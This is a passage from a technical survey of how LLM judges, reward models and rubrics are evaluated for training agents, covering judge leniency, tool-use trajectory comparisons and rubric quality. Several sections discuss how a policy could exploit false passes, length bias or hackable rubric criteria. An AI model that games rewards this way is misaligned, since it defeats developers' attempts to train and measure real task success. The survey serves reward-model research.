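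Sun and colleagues blame the leniency on the judges' reliance on the agent's text, and they tested this by removing parts of the input. Without the record of reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, moved accuracy by less than half a point. The experiment shows that the text matters more than the number of screenshots. It is weaker evidence that the text misleads judges, because removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so the reasoning helped on balance. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim, for instance from "done" to "not finished", and count how many verdicts flip.

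Judges are also inconsistent. When the same judge evaluated the same trajectory twice with some randomness in its sampling, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. This barely affects average accuracy, but in training each verdict becomes a reward, and one flipped verdict can distort the advantages of its whole group.

A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the trajectories, which Sun and colleagues find more encouraging. But this figure means little, since pairing a judge that passes everything with one that fails everything would give 100%.

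Cost matters more in training than in evaluation. In Sun and colleagues' example, a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts. They estimate that these would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. To train OS-Shepherd, they collected about 100,000 written judgments on trajectories where several strong judges agreed. Training turned a very lenient model into a balanced one. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, while the share of hard successes it passed fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

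OS-Shepherd-9B has higher accuracy on the hard set than Gemini 3 Flash (60.2% against 57.0%) but a lower J. It is more accurate because it is stricter and most attempts in the set failed, not because it tells successes and failures apart more reliably. Strictness may still help in training, where a policy can exploit false passes more easily than false failures. Sun and colleagues do not report training an agent with it, so it is not yet known whether the added strictness makes up for the lower J.

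#### How much the prompt changes

*CUARewardBench* suggests that a judge's leniency depends partly on the prompt. It contains 272 trajectories from seven agents working on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and people relabelled all of them. The strongest of the seven judges was GLM-4.5V, an open model. Its results with two prompts, converted from percentages to counts, were as follows.

| Prompt | False passes (of 133 failures) | False failures (of 139 successes) | Accuracy | J |
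|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe each screenshot, then decide | 39 | 10 | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| Also look for redundant steps, the first error and a better action | 22 | 32 | 80.1% | 0.60 |

The longer prompt nearly halved the false passes and tripled the false failures, but J hardly changed. A developer can therefore make a judge stricter by changing its prompt, but that alone doesn't make it a better judge. An evaluator should try several prompts with each judge before comparing how lenient the judges are.

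The Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 errors that GLM-4.5V made with the longer prompt by cause. Faulty reasoning accounted for 19, misread screenshots for 16, misunderstood actions for 9 and missing knowledge of the software for 8. In one of the reasoning errors, the judge recognized that the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, then reversed its conclusion. The last error was unavoidable because the task was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes and no screenshot showed the file's size. A short program could have checked the size immediately, so programmatic checks and judges can each catch errors that the other misses.

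To reduce errors, the team combined three judge-and-prompt pairings and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the attempts the ensemble judged to be failures had failed. But the ensemble gave a verdict on only about 65% of the trajectories, as calculated from the paper's other results. The undecided ones are probably the hard ones, from which a policy may have the most to learn. The team lists this bias as an open question and hasn't tested the method in reinforcement learning.

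Training a small judge on a narrow set of tasks made it less accurate overall. SE-WSM-7B was trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in Chrome. Its accuracy across all ten software categories was 54.8%, while the model it was built on scored 59.6% with the same prompt.

### Pairs of tool-using trajectories

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, tests reward models on comparing two trajectories instead of giving a verdict on one. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, with between 2 and 64 turns each and an average of 10.6. Both trajectories in a pair have the same request and tools. The pairs test four skills: refusing unsafe requests, recognising when no tool can help, planning, and recovering from tool errors.

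About 70% of the trajectories come straight from agents, and the rest have inserted faults. A program inserts some faults by changing a detail, such as a budget or a date. A language model inserts the others by rewriting a good trajectory to contain one fault, without changing the tool calls and outputs. Three language-model judges scored each trajectory against a rubric, and another pass compared the two trajectories in each pair directly. People then checked 291 pairs and agreed with one another well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means complete agreement.

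Qwen-Plus had the best average, 69.96%, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model INF-ORM scored 69.21%. Eleven models lie within three points of the top, and the average has a margin of error of about three points, so their order is unreliable. Results on individual skills vary much more. GPT-5 chose correctly in 84.8% of the safety pairs, while the reward models that output a single number scored between 49% and 59% on them. But there are only 51 safety pairs, and they count as much towards the average as the 361 pairs on error recovery.

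An agent trained with these judges would learn bad habits from their typical mistakes. When no tool was relevant, the judges often preferred an agent that called a tool to one that answered directly. After a tool error, they rewarded agents for repeating the failed call. When the user changed the request halfway through, weaker judges rewarded the agent that completed the original plan.

#### The effect of length

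Wang and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply when the input exceeds 32,000 tokens, with several judges falling below chance. They suggest that comparing two full trajectories at once overloads the judge. This is plausible, but the drop may be based on only a handful of examples, because very few pairs can be that long. The longest preferred trajectory has about 17,800 tokens and the longest rejected one about 29,600, and the average in every category is below 6,600.

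The number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Judges | Reward models that output a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Judges did better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, so the table doesn't support a general rule that judges fail on long tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the short trajectories come from the category without a relevant tool, where the difficulty has nothing to do with length. The evidence of failure on long tasks is stronger for reward models that output only a number, which do little better than guessing beyond 30 turns.

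In OSReward, failed attempts are much longer than successful ones. A judge could treat length as a sign of failure, which would inflate its score. In group-relative training, such a judge would favour the shortest attempt at each task whether or not it succeeded. Evaluators can check for this by testing the judge on successes and failures of similar length.

### Single steps and tool calls

Tests on single steps need a correct action and a wrong one that could follow the same history. How difficult the tests are depends largely on where the wrong actions come from.

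*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from Lù and colleagues' *AgentRewardBench*, uses responses from ten models that can read images. The researchers gave the models the same situations and sorted their responses into right and wrong. Three small models then judged ten pairs of responses for each situation, and the researchers kept pairs of medium or high difficulty. After a manual check, 1,136 pairs remained, covering phones, websites, desktop software, driving, Minecraft, a virtual home and travel planning.

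Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average, 61.6%, followed by GPT-4o with 61.4%. These models are from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. On the safety pairs, the stronger models did worse than guessing. GPT-4o chose the safe action in 39.2% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 22.4%. Some of these pairs involve pop-ups designed to get an agent to click on them, which may also mislead the judge. The selection of difficult pairs may also have lowered the scores, since it favours pairs that models tend to get wrong.

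In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2025) introduce FC-RewardBench, which covers only tool calls. Each of its 1,500 items has a request, a list of tools, a correct call and a wrong one. The requests and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. To get the wrong calls, the researchers ran 25 models with between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters and kept calls that didn't match the correct ones. In 650 items, the wrong call has an incorrect value, such as five players instead of six. Another 403 name the wrong function, and 245 have the wrong number of calls.

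General-purpose reward models did poorly on these items, while all six large language models used as judges scored above 80%. The researchers' own reward models did best, but the comparison favours these models because they were trained on 180,000 examples produced in much the same way as the benchmark, with wrong calls from a smaller pool of models.

TRBench-BFCL also builds on the Berkeley leaderboard, but it includes the earlier conversation and tool output. Wang and colleagues say the judge assesses one response in this context, often a slice of a longer trajectory. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) also uses slices, each with a correct action and a plausible wrong one. It gets some wrong actions by sampling alternatives at a single step of a known trajectory, and others from complete runs in which the agent made a mistake. The complete runs are closer to training, where an agent often has to continue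 from its own earlier mistakes.

*CUARewardBench* has 346 labelled steps in addition to its whole trajectories. It defines a correct step as one that makes success more likely:

P(success after the step) > P(success before the step)

An incorrect step lowers the probability of success, and a redundant one doesn't change it. The annotators mostly left out redundant steps, which do little harm and are hard to identify reliably. They concentrated on good steps that an agent could easily have missed and bad steps that look reasonable. They also labelled bad steps in successful attempts and good steps in failed ones, so a judge can't score well just by guessing whether the attempt succeeded.

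When shown the trajectory only up to the step in question, the best single judge got 67.9% of the steps right, far below the 82.0% for whole trajectories. With a different prompt that showed the whole trajectory, GLM-4.5V had an accuracy of 66.9%, but it caught 67.7% of the bad steps instead of 44.5% and approved fewer good ones. How much of the trajectory the judge sees matters when choosing a test, because a judge that guides a search has to assess a step before anyone knows what follows, while a judge in reinforcement learning can wait until the attempt is over.

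Another problem with this definition is that the probability of success after a step depends on which agent continues from there. Closing a document without saving may ruin a weak agent's attempt, while a strong agent notices and redoes the work. As the policy improves in training, some steps that once deserved a low reward become harmless, and fixed labels can't reflect this.

### Tests against downstream use

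Three of the benchmarks compared their scores with performance in use, but none did so with reinforcement learning. The correlation for Plan-RewardBench is calculated from the paper's results.

| Source | Use tested | Reward models compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Search on 100 web tasks | 5 | 0.98 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Best-of-32 on five tool-use tests | 11 | 0.84 on average |
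| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-4 on BFCL | 5 | 0.92 |

Men and colleagues used a search method called A*, in which the reward model scores partial attempts and the agent returns to a more promising one when the score drops. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and only the reward model changed. The correlation was 0.98, but with only five reward models the true value could be as low as about 0.73. The five also ranged from very small models to GPT-4o, so almost any sensible test would have put them in roughly the right order.

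Agarwal and colleagues have the broadest evidence, covering six agents and five sets of tasks. Average correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across the agents. Of the 11 reward models, three were their own, trained specifically on tool calls, and eight were general-purpose. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the gap between the two groups, which does not help a developer choose between two specialised models.

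Their results also show that a reward model can lead a test of single calls and still make an agent worse at multi-turn tasks. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, picking the best of 32 attempts with their largest reward model, which leads FC-RewardBench, helped every agent they tested. On multi-turn tasks, the same method raised the share that Qwen3-8B solved from 26.4% to 31.5%, but lowered the share for an 8-billion-parameter agent from the xLAM-2 series from 67.0% to 61.6%.

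In Wang and colleagues' best-of-4 test, each reward model picked one of four attempts by Qwen3-32B at each task. Picking at random scored 49.3, and always picking a correct attempt when there was one would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, closing about half of that gap. The weakest reward model, which was close to guessing on Plan-RewardBench, scored 49.4, no better than chance.

Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing a reward model in training, but they used it to select data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different portions of a set of 16,000 tool-use examples. Training on the 8,000 examples that their reward model scored highest led to an average of 62.5% on six tests, compared with 58.4% for a random 8,000 and 61.0% for all 16,000. This shows that the reward model is useful for filtering, but not that FC-RewardBench can identify good filters, because they tried only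 one. The policy also learned from a fixed set of examples, so the experiment couldn't test whether a policy would learn to make calls that the reward model overrates.

SWE-RM found that two reward models can perform almost equally well in best-of-N sampling and still lead to very different results in reinforcement learning. The correlations in the table therefore support using these benchmarks to evaluate reward models for search and for choosing among attempts, but not yet for training.

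### Problems with the wrong examples

A benchmark can overrate a reward model if something other than the error gives its wrong examples away. In FC-RewardBench, every correct call comes from the reference data and every wrong one from a language model, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning what the reference calls look like. Edited trajectories have a similar weakness, because the rewritten passage may not fit the text around it. Wang and colleagues match lengths within each pair and discard clumsy edits, which removes the most obvious clues. The safest comparison is still between two unedited attempts by the same agent.

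Some rejected trajectories have only minor faults. One of Wang and colleagues' planning examples asks an agent to add 5, 10 and 15 and then solve equations that use the total. In the rejected trajectory, the agent makes every calculation correctly but adds the three numbers a second time. The judge is supposed to prefer the trajectory without the extra call. Redundant calls are among the most common faults in the rejected planning trajectories, so a low planning score may mean that a judge gives efficiency less weight than the rubric does, not that it misses failures. Whether this matters depends on the developer's application, because an extra sum does almost no harm but an extra payment would be a serious error.

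In other pairs, both trajectories are bad. In one, a user asks about a storm, but the agent's only tools search for wallpapers. In both trajectories, the agent offers to look up the weather with tools that don't exist. The benchmark ranks the first higher because in the second the agent also asks which weather website the user likes. A judge can rank this pair correctly and still give both trajectories a high reward. A comparison can't catch that error, but it would show up in a test that requires a separate verdict for each trajectory.

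The opposite problem arises when a task has several valid solutions. If an evaluator marks every action that differs from the reference as wrong, a judge loses points for recognising a good alternative. An agent looking for a product can use the search bar or browse the categories, and an optional setting in a tool call may make no difference to the result. FC-RewardBench includes 78 calls whose fault is a missing optional setting. Men and colleagues had graduate students remove pairs in which the supposedly wrong action was right, but otherwise relied on the labels in the original data sets. The problem affects whole trajectories less if people judge the result, as they did for AgentRewardBench, because any route that ends in success counts.

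The age of the agents also limits what these benchmarks can predict. The agents in *CUARewardBench* solved between 25.9% and 50.8% of OSWorld's tasks, and the web agents in AgentRewardBench are from the same period. Weak agents often fail visibly, by repeating themselves or giving up. A stronger agent makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of its failures look like successes. OSReward's hard set gives some idea of the effect. Opus 4.8 misses 11% of the failures in the full set and 30% of those in the hard set. The hard set isn't a perfect stand-in for a stronger agent's failures, though, because Sun and colleagues chose cases that confused people, and some of the labels may be doubtful.

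None of these benchmarks reports how well a judge separates several attempts at one task by the same agent, which is what GRPO needs and what AgentOmnia's measures were designed to capture. AgentRewardBench comes fairly close, but its attempts at each task come from up to four different agents. Judges are even less reliable at picking the best of several successful attempts. Sun and colleagues had people grade 440 successful trajectories for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request. On the second scale, which has two levels in practice, GPT-5.5 did best, with an average accuracy of 58.7% across the levels, where a judge that always gave the same grade would get 50%. A developer who wants to reward the quality of successes as well as their number would be training largely on noise.

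## Whether a rubric asks for the right things

A rubric reward can be wrong because the criteria don't describe a good answer or because the judge applies good criteria incorrectly. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors using 100 pairs of responses. People and Gemini each picked the better response in every pair, once with a rubric written by human experts and once with a rubric written by Gemini.

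| Who applied the rubric | Expert rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Replacing the expert rubric with Gemini's lowered the score by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini applied it, while having Gemini apply the rubric instead of people lowered it by 7 to 9. On these pairs, the criteria mattered far more than the grading, which needs to be tested separately with the rubric held fixed.

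### Qualities of a good rubric

Coverage is the share of the requirements for a good answer that a rubric includes. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), no criterion covers a factual error in the response, so the error does not lower the score. A policy may learn to exploit such gaps. Evaluators usually estimate coverage by matching a rubric's criteria to an expert's, and the estimate depends on who or what does the matching. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two language models to match the same generated rubrics to expert ones. Estimated coverage was 52% with one model and 42% with the other.

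Discriminative power is a criterion's ability to separate better responses from worse ones. In group-relative training, a criterion that every attempt meets has no effect on the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every reward. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, measure discriminative power with sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model:

strong–weak edge = pass rate of the stronger model's responses − pass rate of the weaker model's responses

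If the stronger model passes a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker model passes it 30% of the time, the edge is 0.5. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The two models were GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are so far apart in ability that a criterion could have a large edge and still not distinguish between two attempts by the same policy.

Qian and colleagues instead use the variance of a criterion's scores across two responses. This measure ignores direction, so a criterion that always favours the worse response can score highly. They found that 17.8% of the criteria they selected only for their behaviour on sample responses were invalid for the task. Asking the generator to write discriminative criteria barely helped. Filtering for validity first and then testing on sample responses worked best, but it raised accuracy on RubricBench pairs only from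 48.1% to 49.9%, which is about the level of guessing.

An atomic criterion contains one requirement. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested what happens when criteria contain several. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. A response that names one sign gets all 6 points, but only 2 if the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs, a response that names two gets 0 points before the split and 4 after it.

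Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria in HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria, and had the same judge grade the same responses again. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 19 points. The ranking of six language models, averaged over 512 conversations, didn't change. But GRPO compares attempts at a single conversation, where an unsplit "at least one" criterion would give the same score to an attempt that names one of three signs and an attempt that names all three. The policy would get no extra reward for naming more. Dixit and Hosseini point out that the physician may have intended this.

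Criteria should also be unambiguous. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' marks better than chance from the rubric's text alone, and takes this as a sign of ambiguous wording. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would produce the same result.

Finally, the weights should match the importance of the criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, test this with a measure from 1975, the content validity ratio. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is

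CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Four votes out of five give a ratio of 0.6. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the weights had a negative rank correlation with this ratio, so the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. However, the "experts" who voted were five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that a language model disagreed with the human authors about what matters, and either could be right.

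Errors in the weights may do little damage. Qian and colleagues combined the same marks in four different ways, and accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across two judges. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that removing importance labels didn't hurt the trained policy.

### RubricBench

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of responses from three existing preference collections: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were hard in at least one of these ways:

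- The prompt has several requirements, some of them unstated. A request to explain blockchain to grandparents, for instance, implies avoiding jargon.
- The rejected response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- The final answer isn't enough to decide which response is better. To find such pairs, the researchers had several judges explain their verdicts and looked for explanations with at least two kinds of reasoning error.

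Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They saw only the instruction, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred response. A senior reviewer merged the two drafts and kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

The researchers then gave each judge no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or the expert rubric. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

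| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric | Gap between own and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

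GPT-4o-mini was the weakest of the seven judges when each wrote its own rubric. With an expert rubric, it was 13 points more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro was with its own. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% accuracy however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the expert rubric.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Two judges score well below 50% without a rubric, which is possible only because the benchmark over-represents pairs where the worse response looks better. Zhang and colleagues also chose some pairs because judges had reasoned badly about them, which disadvantages similar models when they write rubrics. The newest judge in the table is from February 2026, so current models may do better.

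Model-written rubrics can reward the wrong behaviour. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. The problem is worst on safety prompts, where the preferred response is often a refusal but Gemini 3 Flash's own criteria tended to reward doing what the user asked. The model chose correctly in 25.3% of these pairs with its own rubric and in 91.3% with the expert one.

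Longer rubrics didn't fix the mismatch with expert criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared five rubric-writing methods, which recovered between 26% and 54% of the expert criteria. More than half of each method's criteria matched none of the experts'. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) argues, based on legal tasks, that models' main weakness is ranking criteria, not generating them.

### Overlap with an expert's rubric

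The simplest way to score a generated rubric is to compare its text with an expert's. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, find the closest match for each criterion and average the similarities in both directions:

P = average, over generated criteria, of the similarity to the closest expert criterion

R = average, over expert criteria, of the similarity to the closest generated criterion

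F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The similarity can be a measure of shared words, such as ROUGE, or a language model's rating of how close the meanings are. Dhole and Agichtein also count missed criteria (expert criteria with no match above a threshold), hallucinated criteria (generated ones with no such match) and redundant pairs of generated criteria. "Hallucinated" is too harsh, because a criterion the expert didn't think of can be valid.

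An example shows why overlap can mislead. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Answer A warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin and says not to take the two drugs together. Answer B says it is safe with food and adds that ibuprofen slightly raises the risk of bleeding.

| Criterion | Share of words in common with the expert's (F1) | Answer A | Answer B |
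|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: "States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin" | 1 | Met | Not met |
| "States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" | 0.80 | Met | Met |
| "Tells the user not to combine these two medicines" | 0.10 | Met | Not met |

The second criterion repeats most of the expert's wording but gives both answers the same score, so a policy would learn nothing from comparing them. The third shares only the word "the" with the expert's criterion but separates the answers correctly.

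Dhole and Agichtein's results show the same problem on 300 HealthBench prompts. Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics, and a judge graded one physician-written response per prompt twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| How Qwen3-14B produced the rubric | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Similar meaning | Agreement of scores |
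|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With random expert rubrics as examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| After fine-tuning on expert rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After GRPO, partly rewarded for similarity | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| RubricRAG: with expert rubrics for similar prompts | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Training with GRPO made the rubrics more similar to the experts' in wording and meaning, but the scores agreed less than before. RubricRAG did best on every measure, although its rubrics were more repetitive.

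Text comparison also leaves out the points attached to each criterion. Dhole and Agichtein print a rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from instructions alone for a case about a woman in labour at a rural health post. One criterion, "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", is worth −5, so a judge that applies it literally will penalise good advice. The rubric's ten criteria carry 17 positive and 17 negative points, so a response that meets all of them scores 0. Giving negative points to good behaviour may be a common mistake, since the average score under rubrics written this way was −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

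### Agreement with experts' scores and preferences

Tkachenko and colleagues compare rubrics by the scores they produce rather than by their wording. They score eight responses to each prompt, each from a different language model, with both the generated rubric and the expert's, then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This is closer to what GRPO needs than Dhole and Agichtein's correlation, which uses one response per prompt and so can't show whether a rubric correctly ranks several responses to the same prompt. *GenRubric* (2026) uses a similar test on 700 prompts.

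The Rubricon method writes five draft rubrics, keeps the one with the largest average strong–weak edge, then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, its average correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the best alternative. Writing deliberately bad responses and looking for faults the rubric missed helped more than checking the rubric against the prompt's explicit requirements, which added almost nothing. Pooling all five drafts gave a correlation of 0.402 and used 103 criteria per prompt, about three times as many as Rubricon.

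Tkachenko and colleagues also tested agreement with human preferences on RubricBench, counting a pair only if the rubric's scores for the two responses differed by more than 0.10. With Rubricon, only about half of the pairs met this threshold, and the scores matched the human preference on 59.8% of those. With OpenRubrics, a rival, 62% of the pairs met it and the scores matched on 57.5% of those, so OpenRubrics agreed with the human preference on more pairs overall.

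### Policies trained on generated rubrics

The most direct test of a set of rubrics is to train a policy on them. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with RRD's. On 500 other prompts, graded with the physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon policy scored 0.739 and the RRD policy scored 0.708. The difference remained when two other judges graded the same responses, so it isn't specific to the judge used in training. The RRD policy still improved on the starting model by about three-quarters as much as the Rubricon policy did.

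This result agrees with the rank correlations on HealthBench, where Rubricon also led (0.388 against 0.365). But two rubric sources are too few to establish that the correlation predicts training results. The confidence interval for the difference (0.021 to 0.043) accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs.

Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests that the gap in RubricBench overstates how much model-written rubrics hurt training. Their policy scored only about three points lower with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones, and slightly higher when the model-written rubrics were based on a reference answer. Training uses many ordinary prompts, so rubrics that fail on a few hard ones can still improve the policy on average. But the average could hide serious failures on safety prompts, where RubricBench found the largest gap.

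### Rubrics that do harm

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found in *C2* that a poor rubric can be worse than none. They sampled five rubrics for each pair of responses in the Hard part of RM-Bench, had GPT-5 rate the rubrics, and selected 300 pairs with at least one good and one poor rubric. The table shows the accuracy of two judges trained to compare responses.

| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
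|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Part of this effect comes from the experiment's design. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so the poor group contains many rubrics that favour the wrong response. The experiment shows that judges follow bad rubrics, but it doesn't measure how often models write them.

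Results without this selection are mixed. Across four benchmarks, self-written rubrics lowered the Tulu judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%. In RubricBench, all seven judges did better with their own rubrics than with none. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which simple generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. A developer should therefore include a judge without a rubric in the comparison.

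The choice of model also matters. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, a test in which language models write their own criteria and apply them. The paper describes the models' evaluations as "consistent within models but fragmented across them". GPT-4o agreed with other models more than Llama did, and scoring was less reliable on factual tasks. The survey concludes that generating a rubric once and using it with every judge is flawed. That goes further than the finding, since a shared rubric may still work well with several judges, but the finding is a good reason to test a rubric with the judge that will apply it in training.

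### A taxonomy of failures

Accuracy can reveal that a rubric is poor without showing what to fix. Aich and colleagues' taxonomy, RIFT (RubrIc Failure Taxonomy), names nine faults.

| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses words such as "clear" with no objective standard |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires a fact check but gives no source or reference |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion |
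| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the prompt requires |
| Misaligned | Grades the wrong objective |
| Rigid | Is stricter or narrower than the prompt |
| Redundant | Counts the same quality more than once |
| Hackable | Allows a high score without a better response |
| Miscalibrated weights | Gives less important criteria more weight |

An earlier version listed eight rubric faults, including "low signal", where a rubric gives nearly equal scores to responses of different quality. The new version omits low signal, although it is the fault most likely to leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

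To test whether the faults can be detected automatically, Aich and colleagues inserted them into 60 expert-written rubrics, one kind at a time. A simple classifier given 17 measures of each rubric's content correctly identified 75% of the inserted faults, choosing among eight kinds. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics directly, identified 56.7%. The comparison favors the classifier because it saw how each measure had changed from the clean original, and no clean original is available for a rubric with unknown faults.

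The experiment also exposed a weakness in the rubric's average relevance score. Merging several criteria into one raised the score, because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A rubric generator trained on that score would learn to write non-atomic criteria.

Dixit and Hosseini applied the eight-fault version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional with five language models as detectors. The share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across the models. The detectors agreed poorly on which criteria or rubrics were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 for each fault. RIFT is useful as a checklist for people who write rubrics, but a fault rate from a single detector is therefore unreliable.

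### Whether experts' rubrics should be the standard

Most of these tests treat the expert's rubric as correct, but there are good reasons to doubt that. The physician-written rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry section of ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, because its expert rubrics had vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision.

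Experts' answers also score poorly under experts' rubrics. In Dhole and Agichtein's experiment, physicians' own responses averaged 0.366, little more than a third of the available points. Perhaps the physicians who wrote the rubrics listed everything a response could usefully include, while those who wrote the answers kept them short. If so, training on the rubrics would teach a policy to write longer answers than a physician would.

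RubricBench removes criteria on which its two annotators differed. This makes the rubrics more reliable but hides how much the annotators disagreed. Some of the remaining criteria are debatable. In the savings example, many users might prefer an estimate that clearly states an assumed interest rate of 3% over a question about the rate.

Evaluators could instead compare rubrics with an outcome that matters in practice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study that did this with business conversion rates. Some rubric dimensions predicted conversion well, and others had almost no correlation with it. Few open-ended tasks have such an outcome, so expert rubrics will often be the best standard available. To estimate how well a generated rubric could match that standard, evaluators can have two experts independently write rubrics for the same prompts and measure how well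 the resulting scores agree. Without that figure, they cannot tell whether Rubricon's correlation of 0.43 is poor or close to the best achievable.

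## Whether a judge applies a rubric correctly

A judge given an expert's rubric can still produce a faulty reward. It may mark individual criteria wrongly, and even mostly correct marks may add up to a reward that ranks the attempts in the wrong order. Evaluators can test for both problems by holding the rubric fixed.

### Agreement on single criteria

To test the marking, an evaluator gives a judge and an expert the same responses and criteria. Criterion-level agreement is the share of response-criterion pairs on which they give the same mark. Two markers who guess will also agree fairly often, so many studies add Cohen's kappa:

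κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the markers would agree if each kept the same share of "met" marks but assigned them at random. If both mark 80% of criteria as met, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Tkachenko and colleagues used more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs from ProfBench to choose a judge for their Rubricon experiments. With their prompt, four judges agreed with the experts at kappas between 0.556 and 0.581. The best was GPT-5 mini, with an F1 score of 0.802. When GPT-5 mini graded the material eight times, its runs agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria, a kappa of 0.943. Its runs agree with one another far more than they agree with the experts. Because it makes nearly the same errors every time, a majority vote over repeated runs would fix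 few of them.

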